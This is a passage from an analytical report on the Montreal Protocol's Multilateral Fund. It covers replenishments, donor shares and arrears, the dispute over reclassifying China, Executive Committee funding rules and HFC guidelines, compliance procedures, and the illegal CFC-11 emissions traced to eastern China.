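| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
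| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The fund's total for 2024–2026 was a record, but donors promised only $51 million more than for the previous period. Nearly all the rest of the increase was money left over, mainly because the pandemic had delayed projects. The new contributions for 2027–2029 are the lowest since the fund's first three years and, adjusted for inflation, they are lower than in those years too.

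The Ozone Secretariat describes the package as "adequate". Many delegates disagreed, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), saying it did not reflect what countries would need. The donors' best evidence is the unspent $335 million, more than a third of the previous budget, since recipients might be expected to have used that money if they had needed it urgently. But money had also gone unspent during the pandemic because projects were late, and late projects still have to be paid for. The panel expected the following period, 2030–2032, to cost another $1.1–1.3 billion, and any work that countries put off for lack of money would add to that.

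The figure was also low because, although each group could refuse the other's offer, the recipients had more to lose if they failed to agree. Without an agreement, the donors would have owed no new contributions for 2027–2029, but the recipients would still have had to meet their deadlines. The recipients could threaten to miss their targets, as Malaysia had hinted in 1999, but a government that misses them risks its standing in the treaty and its access to trade.

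### Dividing the bill

The parties divide new contributions among the non-Article 5 parties using the UN scale of assessments, capping each state's share at 22 percent. Non-Article 5 parties account for only about 65 percent of the UN scale, which covers every UN member, so the parties raise their shares to total 100 percent. Without the cap, the United States, which has 22 percent of the UN scale, would pay about 34 percent. With it, the United States pays 22 percent and the other donors cover the difference. A country with 7 percent of the UN scale, roughly Japan's share, pays about 13 percent.

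For 2027–2029, the American share comes to about $79 million, or $26 million a year.

Donors can pay in cash, by running approved projects themselves, or with promissory notes that the fund's treasurer cashes later on agreed terms. Since 2000 the parties have also fixed an exchange rate for each replenishment, so governments can budget in their own currencies. These arrangements make payment easier but move some risk onto the fund. *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), which the parties commissioned from ICF Consulting, pointed out that the fund loses value when the dollar rises and earns no interest on promissory notes.

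### When a donor does not pay

Donors that fall behind on their contributions to the fund remain eligible for the Committee and keep their votes on it, whereas a state that falls two years behind on its UN dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The parties can urge a donor to pay, but no other donor has to make up the shortfall, so the Committee has less money to allocate in the meantime.

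For the fund's first 13 years this weakness did little harm. ICF Consulting found that donors had paid over 92 percent of their agreed contributions for 1991–2003, excluding disputed sums. Of the 51 donors, 20 still owed something, but together they owed less than about $140 million, since donors had paid nearly $1.6 billion by then. The largest donors must have paid most of their shares for the rate to be so high. ICF Consulting also found cases in which a government had not paid because the treasurer had never sent it a request.

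A separate trust fund, which pays for the Ozone Secretariat and the treaty's meetings, has had more recent trouble. In July 2026 Megumi Seki, the Secretariat's head, warned that if spending continued as usual and only 75 percent of contributions arrived, the trust fund's cash would fall below its required reserve by 2031. Some delegates called unpaid contributions the root cause. The parties' response to arrears is still mild; the previous November, they asked the Secretariat to talk to any state that was two or more years behind. This trust fund costs less than $6 million a year and collects from Article 5 parties as well as donors, so its collection rate is a poor guide to what donors pay into the much larger Multilateral Fund.

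The largest uncertainty is the United States. In 2026 it sat on the Committee, and its delegates in Bangkok argued for a smaller replenishment without opposing the fund. How much of its share it has paid since 2025 is unclear. American delegates cannot promise payment on their own, because Congress has to appropriate the money. If the United States paid nothing for 2027–2029 and nobody else stepped in, the fund's $695 million would shrink to about $616 million. New contributions would fall by more than a fifth, but the total would fall by less because the fund already holds much of the money.

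### The proposal to reclassify China

Donors can also reduce their costs by changing which countries may receive money. In September 2022 the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 to 27, on condition that the government first propose removing China from the treaty's list of developing countries. The United States ratified the amendment on 31 October 2022. The parties have not adopted the proposal, and the panel's 2026 assessment still includes about $24 million for ending China's HCFC production.

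The senators' case is that China has the world's second-largest economy and about 20 percent of the UN scale of assessments, yet pays no assessed share to the fund and draws money from it. However, Article 5 status has never depended on income, and China joined the treaty on the understanding that it would receive help. Reclassification would also subject China to the deadlines for industrialized countries. Those countries had to end nearly all their HCFC use by 2020, so China would be in breach immediately unless the parties gave it special dates. The proposal also had little chance in a vote, since Article 5 parties have enough votes to block it.

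If China were a donor, it and the United States would both be at the 22 percent cap, so the American share would not change. The other donors' shares would fall, with Japan's dropping from about 13 percent to 9. The United States would save money only if the fund's total budget shrank because China no longer received money from it.

Moving China to the non-Article 5 group would also let it compete for one of that group's seven seats on the Committee. If China won a seat and kept voting with developing countries, they would need only three more votes from the donors' side for a majority of that group. A proposal meant to make China pay could therefore have weakened the donors' control of spending.

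The argument about China has continued, now over how to estimate its costs. In 2026 the task force considered using recent, China-specific prices to estimate the cost of China's HCFC phase-out, and noted that this could change the total considerably. When a delegate in Bangkok suggested a separate approach for the largest consumer, the task force replied that it would need guidance from the parties. China opposed any special method for individual countries. Donors that cannot remove a country from the list of recipients can still try to reduce the amount the panel includes for it.

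The parties also disagree about adding recipients. The State of Palestine has asked to be classified as an Article 5 party, which would give it access to the fund, and the United States and Israel have expressed reservations. In November 2025 the parties postponed the question for a year.

The European Union has suggested widening the group that pays through voluntary contributions. In Bangkok, its delegate recalled that the treaty encourages contributions from parties outside the donor group, and another delegate urged every party able to contribute to do so. A rich Article 5 party could contribute without giving up its status or its later deadlines, but it doesn't have to.

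### What an equal vote can protect

Once donors have paid, the equal vote protects recipients, because donors cannot redirect the money to their own priorities without the support of at least four Article 5 members of a full Committee. But this protection covers only the money that donors choose to provide. Recipients could not use their seven seats to increase the $360 million agreed in Kigali.

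Donors keep some control over the money even after paying it, because the parties count unspent funds toward the next replenishment. Suppose four non-Article 5 members of the Committee block $50 million of projects. The money stays in the fund, and at the next replenishment donors can cite it as a reason to contribute $50 million less. Four Article 5 members have the same power to block projects, but their countries gain nothing from a larger balance. Donors are not known to have blocked projects for this purpose, and delays have more ordinary causes.

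The equal vote has still mattered a good deal in practice, because donors kept contributing. They agreed to new contributions of between $400 million and $526 million in each of the eleven replenishments from 1994 to 2026, although nobody could force them to. They wanted the chemicals phased out and had few cheaper ways to get other countries to do it. If that interest weakens, the Committee will have less to spend, even though recipients will still hold half its seats.

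## How the Committee decides what to pay for

Governments, implementing agencies and the fund's secretariat settle most of the matters on the Committee's agenda before its fourteen members meet. One example is Nigeria's plan for cutting HFCs, which reached the Committee in June 2026.

### One country's request

The Committee usually first gives a country a small grant to draft its national plan. The country's ozone office, the government team that runs the treaty's work there, then writes the plan with an implementing agency. The agency also lists the work in a three-year business plan. The Committee endorses the agencies' combined business plans, but according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), this does not commit it to the projects or the amounts.

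The Committee approved Nigeria's first HFC plan in December 2024, but Nigeria then obtained a revised baseline, which obliged it to cut more than it had agreed. It returned with extra activities and a 2029 target 17 percent below the new baseline, compared with the 10 percent the treaty requires.

Nigeria also wanted to study whether it could produce hydrocarbon refrigerants, such as propane, at home. The secretariat pointed out that the fund covers such costs only under its rules for chemical producers, and that Nigeria has no record of producing HFCs or HCFCs. The study was then dropped from the plan. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, objected that the rule helps only countries that once made harmful chemicals to start making harmless ones, and leaves the others dependent on imports (EIA, 2026).

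The secretariat sorts requests into two lists. It recommends blanket approval for requests it has no outstanding concerns about, and the Committee can approve that whole list together. It puts forward the others, including Nigeria's plan, for individual consideration.

Members turn down few requests at this stage. In December 2024 they declined to consider one of six energy-efficiency pilot projects and postponed one request for preparation money. In May 2025 they approved all but one of the requests for work other than investment in equipment. These counts are a poor measure of how much the process cuts, because they leave out items that governments drop during the secretariat's review, as Nigeria did.

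The Committee approves a plan in principle and releases only the first installment. To get the next one, the country must report what it did with the money and submit a work plan for the coming period. Independent verification of national plans is one of the fund's main strengths, according to MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020). That assessment was made in 2019 for a network of 19 governments, most of them donors. Verifying the use of chemicals in a small country costs up to $30,000, so the Committee chooses which small countries to check each year.

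The Committee can also ask for money back. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), another implementing agency, had a grant to help Petra Engineering, a Jordanian company, switch its large rooftop air conditioners from HFCs to propane. In December 2024 the Committee invited a proposal to use the equipment to make propane chillers instead, at no extra cost to the fund. Five months later the Committee told UNIDO to return the remaining money by the end of July.

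### What a factory can claim

In December 2024 the Committee agreed how much it would pay factories to stop using HFCs. Suppose a factory uses 40,000 kilograms of HFCs a year to make household air conditioners and wants to switch to propane, which does very little harm to the climate but is flammable. It needs new charging machines, gas detectors and ventilation, which cost $320,000. Over the period the fund covers, safer components cost an extra $7.00 for each kilogram of HFCs replaced, and propane saves $2.50 per kilogram. A company from a non-Article 5 country owns a quarter of the factory.

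| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | Machines, detectors, ventilation | $320,000 |
| Net operating cost | 40,000 kg × ($7.00 − $2.50) | $180,000 |
| Incremental cost | $320,000 + $180,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per kilogram | $500,000 ÷ 40,000 kg | $12.50 |
| Deduction for foreign ownership | 25% of $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Grant | $500,000 − $125,000 | $375,000 |

For this kind of factory, the Committee allows up to $7.60 a kilogram for operating costs and $13.60 a kilogram in total. The request is within both limits. If the machinery had cost $420,000, the total would have been $600,000, or $15.00 a kilogram, and even a factory with no foreign owner could have received at most $544,000. If propane had saved more than the components added to costs, the difference would have reduced the grant.

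The overall limit is $9.00 a kilogram for polyurethane foam and $16.50 for commercial refrigeration. Small firms can get more, because they spread the cost of new machines over less output. A small air-conditioner maker, using 15 tonnes or less, can claim 32 percent above the usual limit, or about $17.95 a kilogram. But a firm does not count as small if it makes more than 40,000 units a year, or if any multinational, even one from an Article 5 country, owns part of it.

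Many small countries have no such factories and use HFCs only to service equipment. The Committee pays them a fixed sum for reaching the treaty's 10 percent cut, from $135,000 for a country that uses less than 15 tonnes a year to $360,000 for one that uses between 300 and 360 tonnes. A country that promises to cut 10 percent from its actual average use, rather than from its baseline, gets a fifth more. All of these countries must agree to meet the 10 percent target without asking for more money.

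These payments are generous compared with what factories get. A country that uses 10 tonnes a year gets $135,000 to cut about one tonne, or $135 a kilogram, ten times what the air-conditioner factory can claim. A board that wanted the largest cut for each dollar would give such countries much less. Still, donors may have had their own reason to support the payments, because the treaty needs even the smallest countries to comply.

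### Where the money goes

In 2025 the Committee approved 286 projects worth $138.2 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). They covered 101 countries, plus one global project. About $57.8 million was for cutting HCFCs, $52.6 million for cutting HFCs and $27.8 million for other work. At its June 2026 meeting alone, the Committee gave another 149 approvals, worth $111.3 million.

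The next table gives the totals UNEP reports for 1991 to mid-2025. The last column shows each region's share of the cuts the Committee had approved in the consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals.

| Region | Projects | Approved funds ($ million) | Share of funds | Share of planned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 3,925 | 2,623 | 61% | 75% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2,528 | 715 | 17% | 14% |
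| Africa | 2,718 | 446 | 10% | 8% |
| Europe | 673 | 135 | 3% | 3% |
| Global projects | 354 | 366 | 9% | – |

Regions' shares of the money have matched their shares of the ozone-depleting chemicals much more closely than their shares of the Committee's seats. Africa has as many reserved seats as Asia and the Pacific but has received about a sixth as much money. China accounts for a large part of Asia's total. By 2004 the Committee had allocated China $450 million, equal to nearly 30 percent of everything donors had paid by then.

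A board run by donors could have distributed the money similarly, since it too would have had to fund projects where the factories were. Disagreements between donors and recipients are a better test of whether equal control changed what the fund did.

### Paying for government offices

An early question was whether the fund should pay for the officials who would run the phase-out. The parties' first list of eligible costs left out national ozone offices. Donors could reasonably argue that governments pay their own civil servants, and that an office, unlike a machine, needs money every year. But many developing countries had nobody whose job was to collect data on CFCs, license imports or prepare a request to the fund.

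The recipients got their way. ICF Consulting found that by 2004 the Committee had paid to set up and run offices in 131 Article 5 parties. The Committee still renews these grants, and in May 2025 it approved emergency support for an office whose building had burned.

This was probably an easy concession for donors, who needed an official in each country to report its consumption and answer for its projects. MOPAN later judged that the fund's partnerships with these offices had been "key" to carrying out the treaty. A donor-controlled board would very likely have funded the offices too, although it might have put a time limit on the grants. Parity was therefore probably not the reason the offices got money, though it may have made the support more durable.

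### Grants or loans

The groups' interests conflicted more over loans. The fund's rules allow it to pay on a "grant or concessional basis", so it can either give money or lend it on easier terms than a bank would offer. From 1995, when the consultants COWI evaluated the fund, the Committee faced calls to lend some of its money instead of giving it away. Lending appealed to donors because repayments from one factory could finance the next.

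Recipients had a strong reply, because donors had promised in the treaty to meet the agreed incremental costs, and a loan covers only part of a cost. Suppose a factory borrows $1 million without interest for eight years and can earn 8 percent a year on money it sets aside. It would have to set aside about $540,000 now to repay the loan, so the loan covers only about $460,000 of its costs.

The donors gave way, and the Committee never agreed to replace grants with loans for compliance costs. In 2004 ICF Consulting reported that the fund had generally provided help as grants, or in kind when a country asked for it.

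The Committee has recently agreed to lend for a different purpose, to help owners of old cooling equipment buy more efficient models. In December 2024 it set aside $40 million for revolving funds, in which repayments finance new loans. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that members approved two of these funds in June 2026, $21.9 million for Thailand and $22.3 million for Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. Local financial institutions will make the loans at low or zero interest, and the money must return to the Multilateral Fund after eight years.

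These borrowers can repay out of their lower electricity bills, whereas a factory that gives up a banned chemical may save nothing. The loans also pay for energy efficiency, which the recipients wanted. During the 2016 negotiations on HFCs, most Article 5 countries asked for extra money for it, according to Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down*. Eight years later they got some of that money, partly as loans, which donors had long preferred.

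This dispute gives the best reason of any in the fund's history to think that parity mattered. A board with a donor majority could have introduced loans in the 1990s over the recipients' objections, and the World Bank, which earns most of its income from lending, could have run the program. But the board would still have needed willing borrowers, and a developing country could have refused a loan and delayed its phase-out for as long as its deadlines allowed.

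### Closing the CFC plants in China and India

Converting refrigerator factories is not enough if chemical companies keep making CFCs, because the fall in demand can make CFCs cheaper for other buyers. In 1999, edie, an environmental news service, reported that China would receive $150 million to close all its CFC plants over ten years. The Committee also agreed to pay India $82 million to end its production. Both countries would get the money in yearly payments tied to verified cuts.

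The two governments had reason to seek compensation for the profits their companies would lose, while donors wanted a fixed price and proof that the plants were closing. According to the slide presentation *The Multilateral Fund*, the Committee based its payments to producers on plant closure but kept open the option of paying to convert plants to other chemicals.

Yearly payments reduced the risk for both sides. If the Committee had given China $150 million in 1999, donors would have had little influence over what China did next. If it had promised the whole sum for 2010, China would have had to close its plants first and trust donors to pay. Because the payments averaged $15 million a year, either side could stop if the other broke its word, and would lose only a small part of the total.

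Closing plants was also cheap. By mid-2025 the Committee had approved $520 million for production projects, or about $4.90 for each kilogram of chemicals they were meant to eliminate, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The figure for refrigeration projects was about $11.60. This comparison makes closures look cheaper than they were, because the factories that had bought the chemicals still had to convert, often with more of the fund's money.

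Seats on the Committee probably had little effect on the price. China and India could bargain because they owned the plants and could lawfully run them for another decade, within the treaty's limits. A donor-controlled board might have opened with a lower offer, but it would have faced the same two governments and had the same reason to pay in installments. Equal control may have helped indirectly by making inspections easier for China and India to accept, since developing countries held half the seats on the body that ordered them.

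The Committee still pays China in this way. In December 2024 it considered a verification report on China's 2023 HCFC production and approved another installment for closing HCFC plants. India was a member of the Committee that year, but China was not. At the same meeting, the Committee told three UN agencies to try new principles for managing the money they transfer to the Chinese government office that handles the projects.

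### The long argument over HFCs

When the parties added HFCs to the treaty in October 2016, they asked the Committee to write guidelines for paying for the cuts, including limits on cost. The Committee took eight years to write them, although UNEP records a deadline of two years.

Article 5 countries wanted the freedom to choose their own technologies and enough additional money from donors. A negotiating text circulated by UNEP combined the two demands and directed the Committee to respect that freedom in its decisions. Another UNEP text called for revising the Committee's rules of procedure to give Article 5 parties more flexibility. It would also have required the Committee's chair to report whenever members changed a country's strategy or choice of technology. The recipients evidently thought that even a committee with equal seats could interfere too much.

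Donors had to worry about paying twice, because many factories had already taken the fund's money to replace CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs and would now want more to replace the HFCs. Donors also had an interest in paying only for cuts measured from actual use, and they argued for this again in Bangkok in 2026.

The parties settled several of these points in 2016, before the Committee began work on them. They agreed that countries would choose their own technologies and that a factory that had already converted once could be paid to convert again. Recipients won these concessions by accepting limits on a new group of chemicals, not through their seven seats on the Committee.

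The remaining questions were mostly about money. The Multilateral Fund's *Decision 80/76* (2017) shows that the Committee's draft still had sections to fill in November 2017. In *Decision 81/67* (2018), the Committee put off more questions to its next meeting. It did not set the limits per kilogram until December 2024.

The Committee took another five months to agree on the "starting point", the maximum amount of HFC use that a country can claim money for cutting. If the Committee based this on a country's baseline, the fund could pay for cuts in HFCs that the country does not use. According to the Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025), members agreed in May 2025 on a way to estimate the maximum. They will review the level at the end of 2029.

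Both groups made concessions in the final text. Donors accepted a wide range of claims, including those from factories that had switched from HCFCs to powerful HFCs with their own money before 2025. For most countries, the Committee can pay for capacity built as late as the end of 2019. Recipients accepted ceilings on price and operating costs, and a rule that the fund will not pay for HFCs that a country exempts because of its hot climate.

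In November 2025 the Committee's Italian chair told the parties, in *Presentation of the work of the Executive Committee*, that the negotiation on funding levels had concluded. The Committee had settled manufacturing and the starting point, but in May members had left open how to count cuts in servicing for the larger users. The agreed limits also apply only to the first stage of each country's plan. The Committee will review its payments for servicing in 2028. In June 2026 it asked for ideas on how the next stages of the plans could change national markets permanently.

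The plans approved so far are closer to what recipients wanted. EIA calculated that 69 of the 84 HFC plans the Committee had approved by June 2026 set a limit for 2029 above the country's average use in 2020–2022. The plan Brazil submitted that month had a limit 10 percent below its baseline but 50 percent above what it used in 2024. Four donor members could have blocked any of the 84 plans in a vote. Donors may have let the plans through because the targets satisfied the treaty, and rejecting them would have amounted to rewriting the terms the parties had agreed in 2016.

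A donor-controlled board could probably have issued guidelines years earlier, with lower limits and starting points closer to actual use. It is much less certain that developing countries would have agreed to cut HFCs at all if such a board had been in charge of the money.

### The price of agreement

Some work continued during the delay because the Committee agreed on some rules separately. In 2023, for instance, it settled what to pay for servicing and began approving plans under those rules. But progress was slow. By mid-2025 the Committee had approved projects to eliminate 12,180 tonnes of HFC use, and countries had eliminated 895 tonnes. Few countries were late by the treaty's standards, because their first limit had applied only since 2024. But factories that might have converted earlier kept building equipment that will need HFCs for years.

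Money accumulated in the meantime. In May 2025 the fund had $594 million available, more than four times what the Committee approved in that whole year. EIA (2025) urged members to spend more and called the unspent budget a missed opportunity. Parity is only part of the cause. Governments often submit their requests for the next installment late, and the pandemic had delayed projects earlier.

The fund's rules are also complicated. A very small factory, using less than 1.5 tonnes of HFCs, can receive up to two and a half times the usual limit if it joins a group project, provided the whole project costs no more than one and a half times the limit. The project must also include all the remaining factories in its industry, and the country can never ask for money for that industry again. Recipients would want the higher limit because it covers workshops that would otherwise be too expensive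 to convert, and donors would want the last condition because it ends their payments for that industry.

MOPAN's assessment supports the view that agreement between unlike parties makes rules more complex. MOPAN found that governments with "very different priorities" had negotiated an elaborate set of rules, which it praised as flexible and careful with money. It also found delays, onerous reporting and documents that outsiders could hardly follow. The praise carries some weight because most of the governments behind the assessment were donors, which had reason to complain if the recipients' equal vote had led to waste. The assessment cannot show how much simpler the rules would have been under another voting system, because a donor-run fund would also have needed limits for foam, refrigerators and air conditioners.

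Reviews of the fund have also been slow. UNEP's *Reviews and evaluation* lists 15 decisions by the parties on the subject from 1993 to 2012. The 1995 evaluation led to a list of 21 actions, according to Kelly, and the parties made further decisions on improving the fund in each of the next three years. They called for the next evaluation in 2001 and received it in 2004. They agreed the terms of the following one in 2010 and made their decision on it in 2012.

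In its 2004 evaluation, ICF Consulting also judged that members had enough information to decide, but that newcomers struggled to learn the precedents the secretariat uses to review projects. Article 5 members were less familiar than other members with the fund's finances. ICF Consulting recommended a short guide for new members. The Committee sometimes avoids adding to the precedents by declaring that a decision does not set one, as it did in May 2025 when it paid for the first part of a country's HFC plan before approving the whole plan.

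Donors still tend to have more experience on the Committee than recipients. Belgium, Japan and the United States sat on it in 2024, 2025 and 2026, while Cuba was the only Article 5 party to sit in all three years. Only two of the seven Article 5 members of 2024 returned in 2025, when the Committee settled the starting point for HFCs. The five states that replaced the others had equal votes, but they were joining an argument that was in its eighth year and that most of the donors already knew well.

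## What equal control did for compliance

Developing countries ended nearly all their use of CFCs by the treaty's 2010 deadline. The Committee, where recipients held half the seats, approved much of the money for this work. But the money itself, the trade limits, better substitutes and the small number of CFC producers all pushed countries toward compliance, and no case in the treaty's history cleanly separates the effect of equal control from these other causes.

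### A duty that depends on money

In London in 1990, the parties linked developing countries' obligations to the payments required of donors. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, developing countries' capacity to meet their limits "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial cooperation and technology transfer.

Under the clause, a country that receives too little support must still take "all practicable steps" to comply. If it cannot comply even then, it may notify the Ozone Secretariat in writing that inadequate funding or technology transfer is the reason. The Secretariat tells the other parties, who decide what to do at their next yearly meeting. Until then, nobody can use the non-compliance procedure against that country.

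The parties decide such cases by the same double majority that applies to the fund. If a country missed its limit and blamed a late grant, a majority of the non-Article 5 parties could block a decision to accept this excuse, and a majority of the Article 5 parties could block a decision to reject it. Deadlock would probably hurt the country, because its protection lasts only until the meeting unless the parties extend it.

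No country appears to have used this clause, but it gives recipients a strong argument when the parties negotiate a replenishment. If donors provide much less than compliance costs, recipients have a legal defense for missing their targets.

Donors that fail to pay have never faced a comparable process. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) found that contributions were the only major commitment the compliance review body had never considered. The parties had deliberately left the legal status of contributions vague. Most donors considered them binding, but the United States treated them as voluntary. From 1990 the United States also became less supportive of a strong compliance procedure, partly because it did not want to be found non-compliant over its payments.

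In the mid-1990s, donors owed $119 million, or 22 percent of what they had agreed to pay. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of this and were themselves asking for help. The parties avoided raising the missed payments because doing so could have reopened the dispute over whether anyone had to pay. Donors therefore usually did not have to explain missed payments, though recipients had to explain missed targets.

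### Who judges a country that misses its target

The Executive Committee pays for compliance, but it does not decide whether a country has broken the treaty. The Implementation Committee, whose vacant seat the parties disputed in 2025 and 2026, examines each case and makes a recommendation to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can begin when another party complains, when the Secretariat notices a possible problem, or when a country reports itself. The Secretariat must forward a complaint to the accused government within two weeks, and the government normally has three months to reply. The Implementation Committee then looks for the causes of the problem and seeks an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A state involved in a case may join the discussion but may not help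 write or adopt the recommendation.

The Meeting can respond to non-compliance with help, a formal caution or the suspension of rights under the treaty, including access to the fund. Norway wanted a tougher system, but some developing countries were wary because they were unsure they could comply. When a country repeatedly fails to comply, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10* directs the Implementation Committee to consider the country's progress and the help it has received.

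Separating compliance judgments from funding decisions reduces two conflicts of interest. If the fund's Committee judged compliance, donors could save money by finding against a recipient, and recipients could protect one another from findings they might later face themselves. Either group could also block a finding with four votes. The Implementation Committee does not require separate approval from each group. The parties choose its ten members by region, although Victor found that in practice it was roughly balanced between industrialized and developing countries.

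However, the separation is incomplete. The fund's staff and agencies have attended the Implementation Committee's meetings since 1992. The fund's Committee also makes agreements with countries that let it reduce or suspend a country's grants if that country misses its targets. The Committee therefore judges compliance with these funding agreements, although the parties still judge compliance with the treaty. A country that promised faster cuts than the treaty requires could lose money without breaching the treaty.

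### From 21 developing countries to all of them

Only 21 developing countries had ratified the treaty when the fund's secretariat opened in January 1991. By 2004 the treaty had 130 Article 5 parties, and by September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

In 1986 developing countries used about 188,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. At its earlier growth rate, their use would have reached about 570,000 tonnes by 1999. Instead, the baseline for that year's freeze was about 212,000 tonnes. The countries then had to halve their use of both by 2005, cut CFCs by 85 percent by 2007, and stop using both by 2010.

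The fund did not cause the whole gap of 358,000 tonnes. The projection assumes growth of about 9 percent a year for 13 years, even though industrialized countries were closing their CFC plants and companies were selling substitutes. Some of the equipment that developing countries bought in the 1990s would have stopped using CFCs even without the fund.

The fund's project records show more directly what it paid for. DeSombre reports that by early 1999 projects had eliminated about a third of the 119,000 tonnes of use they were meant to end, or roughly 40,000 tonnes. By the end of 2002 the figure had reached 127,890 tonnes, according to Kelly. Projects take several years to finish, so some of this increase came from earlier approvals. The treaty's limits had also just begun to apply to developing countries, which gave governments a new reason to finish the work.

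The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the total amount of chemicals phased out since 1991 at 510,094 tonnes. This total adds production to consumption, so a tonne that one factory stopped making and another stopped using can count twice. The fund has approved projects in 144 countries. These countries have stopped using CFCs, halons and three other groups of chemicals, except where the treaty exempts a use. They are still phasing out HCFCs, and their limit on these fell to 32.5 percent of the baseline in 2025.

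### Missing data and missed targets

Most of the early compliance cases concerned missing data, especially the figures needed to set a country's baseline. In 1994, 51 developing countries were late reporting these figures. A decade later, 96 percent of recipients were reporting their yearly data.

The Implementation Committee helped by making governments explain the delay. In 1993 it invited nine countries to do so. Six came, and five countries supplied data at the meeting or shortly before it. But Victor judged that the fund's grants for collecting data had helped much more than these meetings.

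Mauritania's case is better evidence about the effect of money. In 1994 the parties decided that a country would lose its Article 5 status if it did not report its baseline within a year of the fund's Committee approving its national program. When the Implementation Committee recommended removing Mauritania's status, the government supplied the data within days. It stood to lose both its access to the fund and its ten extra years to comply, so the case does not show how much each mattered. Equal control cannot explain the change, because the voting rule of the fund's Committee was the same before and after the threat.

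Some countries kept their Article 5 status by correcting their figures. In 1995 reported use in Kuwait and Lebanon was above the limit for that status. Kuwait said its halon figure contained a typing error, and Lebanon challenged the population estimate, which changed its calculated use per person. The Implementation Committee had the power to check such data, but had never done so at that time.

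After 1999, when developing countries began to face limits, the usual response to a missed target was a plan with yearly benchmarks. North Korea, for example, exceeded its first limit on HCFCs in 2013, and in 2014 the parties accepted its plan to return to compliance.

Some of the Committee's decisions suggest that equal control did not make it lenient, even though half its members came from the group receiving the money. According to DeSombre, China asked the Committee in 1996 to pay for converting a halon plant while building others to increase its halon output. The rules allowed this, but the Committee refused and began to require proof that a country's total use would fall. It also refused to pay for converting or closing plants built after August 1995. The other recipients had good reason to agree, because money spent on a plant that China was replacing would not be available for their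 own factories.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known violation of the CFC ban came after the official phase-out was complete. China had closed nearly all its CFC production by July 2007, and the fund had paid it to do so. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was probably again making CFC-11, once the standard chemical for making insulating foam.

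Their evidence came from air samples. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were normal, but the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen faster and faster as these sources ran down. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. The researchers calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also carried other chemicals typical of eastern Asia.

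A year later, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which recorded sharp rises in CFC-11 when the wind came from polluted areas. They estimated how much each region had released by combining these readings with models of how air moves. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because few stations can detect emissions from other regions.

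According to Kelly, China's agreement to close its CFC plants was meant to eliminate 45,000 tonnes. The extra emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year are about a sixth of that amount. Production was probably higher than emissions, because foam releases most of its CFC-11 slowly.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, which had sent investigators to Chinese foam makers, reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and some of the companies said it made better foam. The supply of one alternative, an HCFC, was also shrinking because of the treaty's limits. China's phase-out of the HCFC may therefore have encouraged some companies to return to CFC-11, which was more harmful.

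China said it would not tolerate illegal production and inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018. It reported closing illegal plants and seizing about 30 tonnes of CFC-11, far less than the atmospheric measurements implied. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed a foam company's owner for ten months after the firm bought about 850 tonnes of CFC-11.

In November 2018 the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. The fund's Committee asked its secretariat to review the systems that countries used to monitor and license these chemicals. In 2019 the Committee also discussed its agreements with China, which promised to strengthen its inspections and to track carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The Committee does not appear to have taken back any money, and the parties do not appear to have formally found China in non-compliance.

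The emissions then fell quickly. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, no higher than before the rise. They thought that prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government might explain the decline, and that the ozone layer's recovery would probably not be substantially delayed. But the foam made in the meantime will keep leaking CFC-11 for decades.

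The Committee's voting rule probably had little to do with either the violation or its end. The Committee had paid for inspections of plants that China declared, which could not find hidden producers. Scientists outside the fund discovered the violation, using research stations they ran. A board controlled by donors might have demanded wider inspections, but it would still have needed China's permission to carry them out.

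Illegal trade was also common in countries that controlled their own phase-outs and received nothing from the fund. In the 1990s smugglers brought so many CFCs into the United States that, according to DeSombre, only drugs exceeded them in value in some ports. High American taxes on legal CFCs made smuggling profitable.

### Russia and a different source of money

Russia is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened without equal control. It was a large producer of ozone-depleting substances and needed foreign money to comply, but it could not use the Multilateral Fund because it was outside the Article 5 group. It got help instead from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate fund in which votes depend partly on how much members contribute.

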